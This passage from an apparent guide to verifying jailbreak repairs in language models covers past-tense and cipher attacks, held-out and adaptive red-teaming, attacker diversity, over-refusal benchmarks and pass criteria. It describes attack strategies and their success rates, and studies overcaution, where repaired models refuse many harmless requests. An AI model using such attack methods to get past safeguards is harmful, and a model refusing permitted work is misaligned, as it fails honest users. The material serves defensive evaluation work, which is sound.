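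The researchers then tried to fix this weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a stock refusal, along with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the fine-tuned models on the other 50 requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics. They measured the attack success rate for the original model on all 100 harmful requests.

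| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense requests answered within 20 attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A small share of past-tense examples closed the gap, but the model trained on the first mix to reach 0% attack success also refused seven times as many harmless requests as the original model. The true increase may be even larger. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones by topic but not by tense, so the test may have missed refusals of honest questions about history.

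The training and test prompts in this experiment came from the same rewriting procedure, so the test used new requests in the same style. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) also changed the style. The researchers assumed that a developer had seen one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned an input filter on these and on harmless prompts.

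The filter cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on new requests that used the same versions of the strategies it was trained on, and by 93.6% on altered versions. For example, the filter was trained on two ciphers, and the altered version used a third. If both kinds of attack succeeded half the time without the filter, they would succeed 0.2% and 3.2% of the time with it, so an attacker who altered the strategy would succeed 16 times as often.

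The variants also changed how the repairs compared. A filter that searched for fixed text patterns did well on the familiar versions but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones. Some variants were also less new than others. For example, the variant of the strategy that fills the prompt with example conversations only added more of them. A tester should therefore report each variant separately and have people who didn't write the training data write the test prompts. For Model A, these writers could change the profession, the institution and where the claim appears in the message.

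### Held-out strategies

Peng and colleagues gave their filter an example of every strategy in the test. To find out how a repair affects an unfamiliar strategy, the developer has to keep at least one strategy out of all the training data, including data generated by automated attackers.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested R2D2, a model trained against an attack in which a computer searches for a string of characters to add to the request. When they rephrased requests as past-tense questions, R2D2 still answered 98% of them within 20 attempts, the highest rate among the eight models in the main test. It also answered 23% of direct requests, so it was weak to begin with. The study didn't test the same model without the extra training, so the training may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't provide general protection.

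A held-out strategy has to work on the old version of the model, or there is nothing for the repair to reduce. The tester also needs base requests that the developer didn't use in training. In this invented example, authority impersonation succeeded 38% of the time before the repair and the held-out strategy 30%, whichever requests the tester used:

| Success rate after the repair | Requests used in training | New requests |
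|---|---|---|
| Authority impersonation | 1% | 4% |
| Held-out strategy | 8% | 29% |

If the tester had used only the training requests, the fall from 30% to 8% would have looked like a general improvement. The results on the new requests show that the model had mostly learned to refuse the training requests, however the user presented them.

If the developer responds to a poor result by adding the held-out strategy to the training data, the next retest needs a different held-out strategy. Keeping several in reserve therefore helps, preferably with an outside tester who reports the success rates but not the prompts.

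### The old attacks again

The tester should then repeat every attack that has worked on the model or its predecessors, because retraining can undo an earlier repair or leave an old weakness in place. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a public attack on DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though that model had refused every direct request. AI4I's persuasion results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 suggest that a new version can also be weaker than the one it replaces.

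This step takes little work if the developer has stored the prompts, and it can run automatically whenever the model, a filter or the system prompt changes. But passing it proves little. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took character strings that other researchers had optimized on an older model and added them to harmful requests. The strings got answers to 47% of the requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% from GPT-4o. Past-tense questions, scored by the same judge, succeeded on GPT-4o for 65% of the requests, so a developer who had tested it only with the old strings would have wrongly thought it very secure.

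### Adaptive attacks

All the tests so far use prompts written in advance, but a real attacker can study the repair and look for a way around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports adaptive attacks that got past 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers that introduced those defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

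Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much it would cost. A developer needs to know both. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimated the cost for four models and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A repair that raises the cost of an attack that much is valuable even if some attackers can still afford it.

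The attackers should also be able to continue a conversation after a refusal, because single-turn and multi-turn attacks can have very different success rates.

A less obvious weakness of automated attackers is that they may hardly try some strategies. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one open model to attack another in three separate runs. The attacker received a reward only when an attack succeeded, and the defender trained on refusals of the successful attacks. By the end, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58 to 85% of test requests against the original defender, up from 4% or less. But its attacks on any one request had become 37 to 39% less varied, measured by how far apart they were in meaning. Part of this drop came from the attacks getting longer, but among attacks of similar length, variety still fell by 28 to 32%.

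An automatic classifier labeled each successful training attack with the closest of seven strategies. Five of them appear here, with the shares from the first and last three batches of attacks in each run:

| Label | Share of the first 541 successes | Share of the last 5,616 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Change of format | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Role play | 3.9% | 2.2% |
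| Obfuscation | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Authority claims | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The table doesn't show whether the defender resisted authority claims, because it gives only shares of successes and Tava didn't count how often the attacker tried each strategy. The claims may have failed every time, or the attacker may have dropped them early because another strategy was already earning rewards.

A strategy's share can fall while its number of successes grows. Roleplay's share nearly halved, but its successes rose from about 21 to about 124 out of the same number of attacks. The labels are also a problem because a prompt that combines strategies gets only one, and "hypothetical framing" includes stories, which many testers would call roleplay.

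If Model A's developer used such an attacker for the retest, a low count for authority impersonation could mean that the repair worked or that the attacker had barely tested it. The tester should therefore run a separate search restricted to claims of authority, set a minimum number of attempts for each strategy and publish the counts. If the attempts are independent, no successes in five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, while no successes in 300 rules out a rate much above 1.3%.

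### Legitimate requests that look similar

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first four steps, so the tester also has to send requests that the model should answer. For the same reason, Maple and colleagues recommend considering their benchmark's scores alongside measures of what the model can do.

The standard test is *XSTest* (2023), a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. It sorts replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and counts a reply that only suggests an alternative as a full refusal. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model fine-tuned to give a fixed refusal refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones.

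Current models refuse few of XSTest's safe prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that six commercial models refused 0.4 to 2.8% of them, or one to seven prompts. The same models refused more of the prompts in two newer sets, 6.2 to 32.8% in OR-Bench-Hard and 15.2 to 45.2% in FalseReject, although these prompts are also meant to be harmless. XSTest can still reveal a large increase in refusals after a repair, but a harder set is more likely to detect a moderate one.

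Jordan also separated refusals that the model wrote from requests that the provider's filter blocked. On OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 wrote the fewest refusals of the six models, at 6.2%, but the filter blocked another 17.4% of prompts, for a total of 23.6%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote slightly more refusals, at 7.0%, but its total would be below 10% even if all its blocked requests in the study had come from this set. The total shows how often honest users are turned away, and the separate figures show whether to adjust the model or the filter.

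Keyword matching is as unreliable here as it is for attacks. Across all the prompts in Jordan's screening, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two judge models agreed on a refusal for 20.9%. It underestimated Opus 5's rate, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

Other successors to XSTest cover particular situations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides 580 single-turn prompts, marks the words likely to trigger a refusal, and includes a separate set of longer conversations. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses legitimate questions from biological research, plus 15 requests that a model should refuse. Those 15 are enough to detect a model that answers everything, but too few to measure a refusal rate precisely. Even if a model refused all 15, the 95% interval for its true refusal rate would run from about 80 to 100%.

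A general test set may still miss the harm a particular repair does. Model A's new training concerned credentials, so the people it is most likely to harm are honest users who mention their jobs, and a test built around alarming words may include few prompts like theirs. Ordinary traffic has the same limitation. Peng and colleagues found that their best filter barely increased refusals of real ChatGPT users' prompts, but the collection had been screened for inappropriate content, and few of those prompts would have looked like attacks. The researchers had also trained the filter on prompts from the same collection.

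*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a better-matched test. Its training data included harmful requests disguised by roleplay and other means. The researchers measured false refusals with XSTest and with harmless requests in adversarial disguises, taken from the dataset that Jiang and colleagues built for *WildTeaming at Scale*. They measured attack success on two further sets of harmful prompts. For Model A, the equivalent of the disguised harmless requests would be ordinary questions from nurses, lawyers and security engineers who mention their work.

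### Weighing false refusals against prevented harm

Whether a repair is worth its false refusals depends on how many users are honest and how serious the harm is. Suppose that Model A receives 10,000 requests citing a profession and that 10 of them are malicious. The repair lowers attack success from 38% to 5% and raises false refusals from 2% to 6%:

| | Before the repair | After the repair | Change |
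|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 10 malicious requests | 3.8 | 0.5 | About 3 fewer |
| Refusals of 9,990 honest requests | 200 | 599 | About 400 more |

The developer blocks about 120 more honest requests for each harmful answer it prevents. That is worth doing to prevent substantial help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent help with forging a sick note. Even in the weapons case, false refusals can harm people, for example when a nurse with a patient waiting can't get an answer about an overdose.

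The developer can often improve this trade-off by applying the stricter rule only to the most dangerous subjects. Suppose all 10 malicious requests are among 500 requests on these subjects. Restricting the repair to those 500 would prevent the same three harmful answers but block only about 20 more honest requests.

The figure of three applies if each malicious user tries only once. If each made five independent attempts, about nine of the ten would succeed before the repair and about two after it, so the repair would stop nearly seven. If they could switch to another strategy that still worked, the repair might stop none of them.

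The tester needs enough harmless requests to detect a rise in refusals. If each version gets a separate set of requests, detecting a rise from 2% to 6% takes about 370 requests per version, by the same calculation as for attack success. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 per version. Sending the same requests to both versions usually reduces these numbers, but XSTest's 250 safe prompts could easily miss a one-point rise, which would mean 100 more refusals in every 10,000 harmless requests.

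### When to call a weakness repaired

The developer should set the criteria before the retest, when nobody yet knows which ones the model will fail. For Model A, they might be:

| Test | Criterion |
|---|---|
| New variants of authority impersonation, on new requests | The upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate is below a limit set by the severity of the harm |
| Held-out strategies | No success rate has risen by more than chance would explain |
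| Old attacks | No attack that an earlier repair stopped works again |
| Adaptive attacks | Every strategy has had its minimum number of attempts, and success costs more than the likely attackers would spend |
| Legitimate requests that cite a profession | The rise in false refusals is below a limit set by the traffic and the severity of the harm |

For a moderate harm, the first limit might be 10%. With one attempt at each of 200 requests, the repair would then pass if 11 or fewer attempts succeeded. For the most severe harms, 200 requests are too few, because the true success rate could be nearly 2% even if no attempts succeeded.

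The tester should also make sure that the success rate didn't fall because of decoding failures or technical faults.

If Model A meets all five criteria, its developer can say that it has repaired the weakness to authority impersonation. To claim that refusal has improved in general, the developer would also need to show that held-out strategies succeed clearly less often on new requests. If only the original prompts have stopped working, the developer can say only that it has blocked those prompts.
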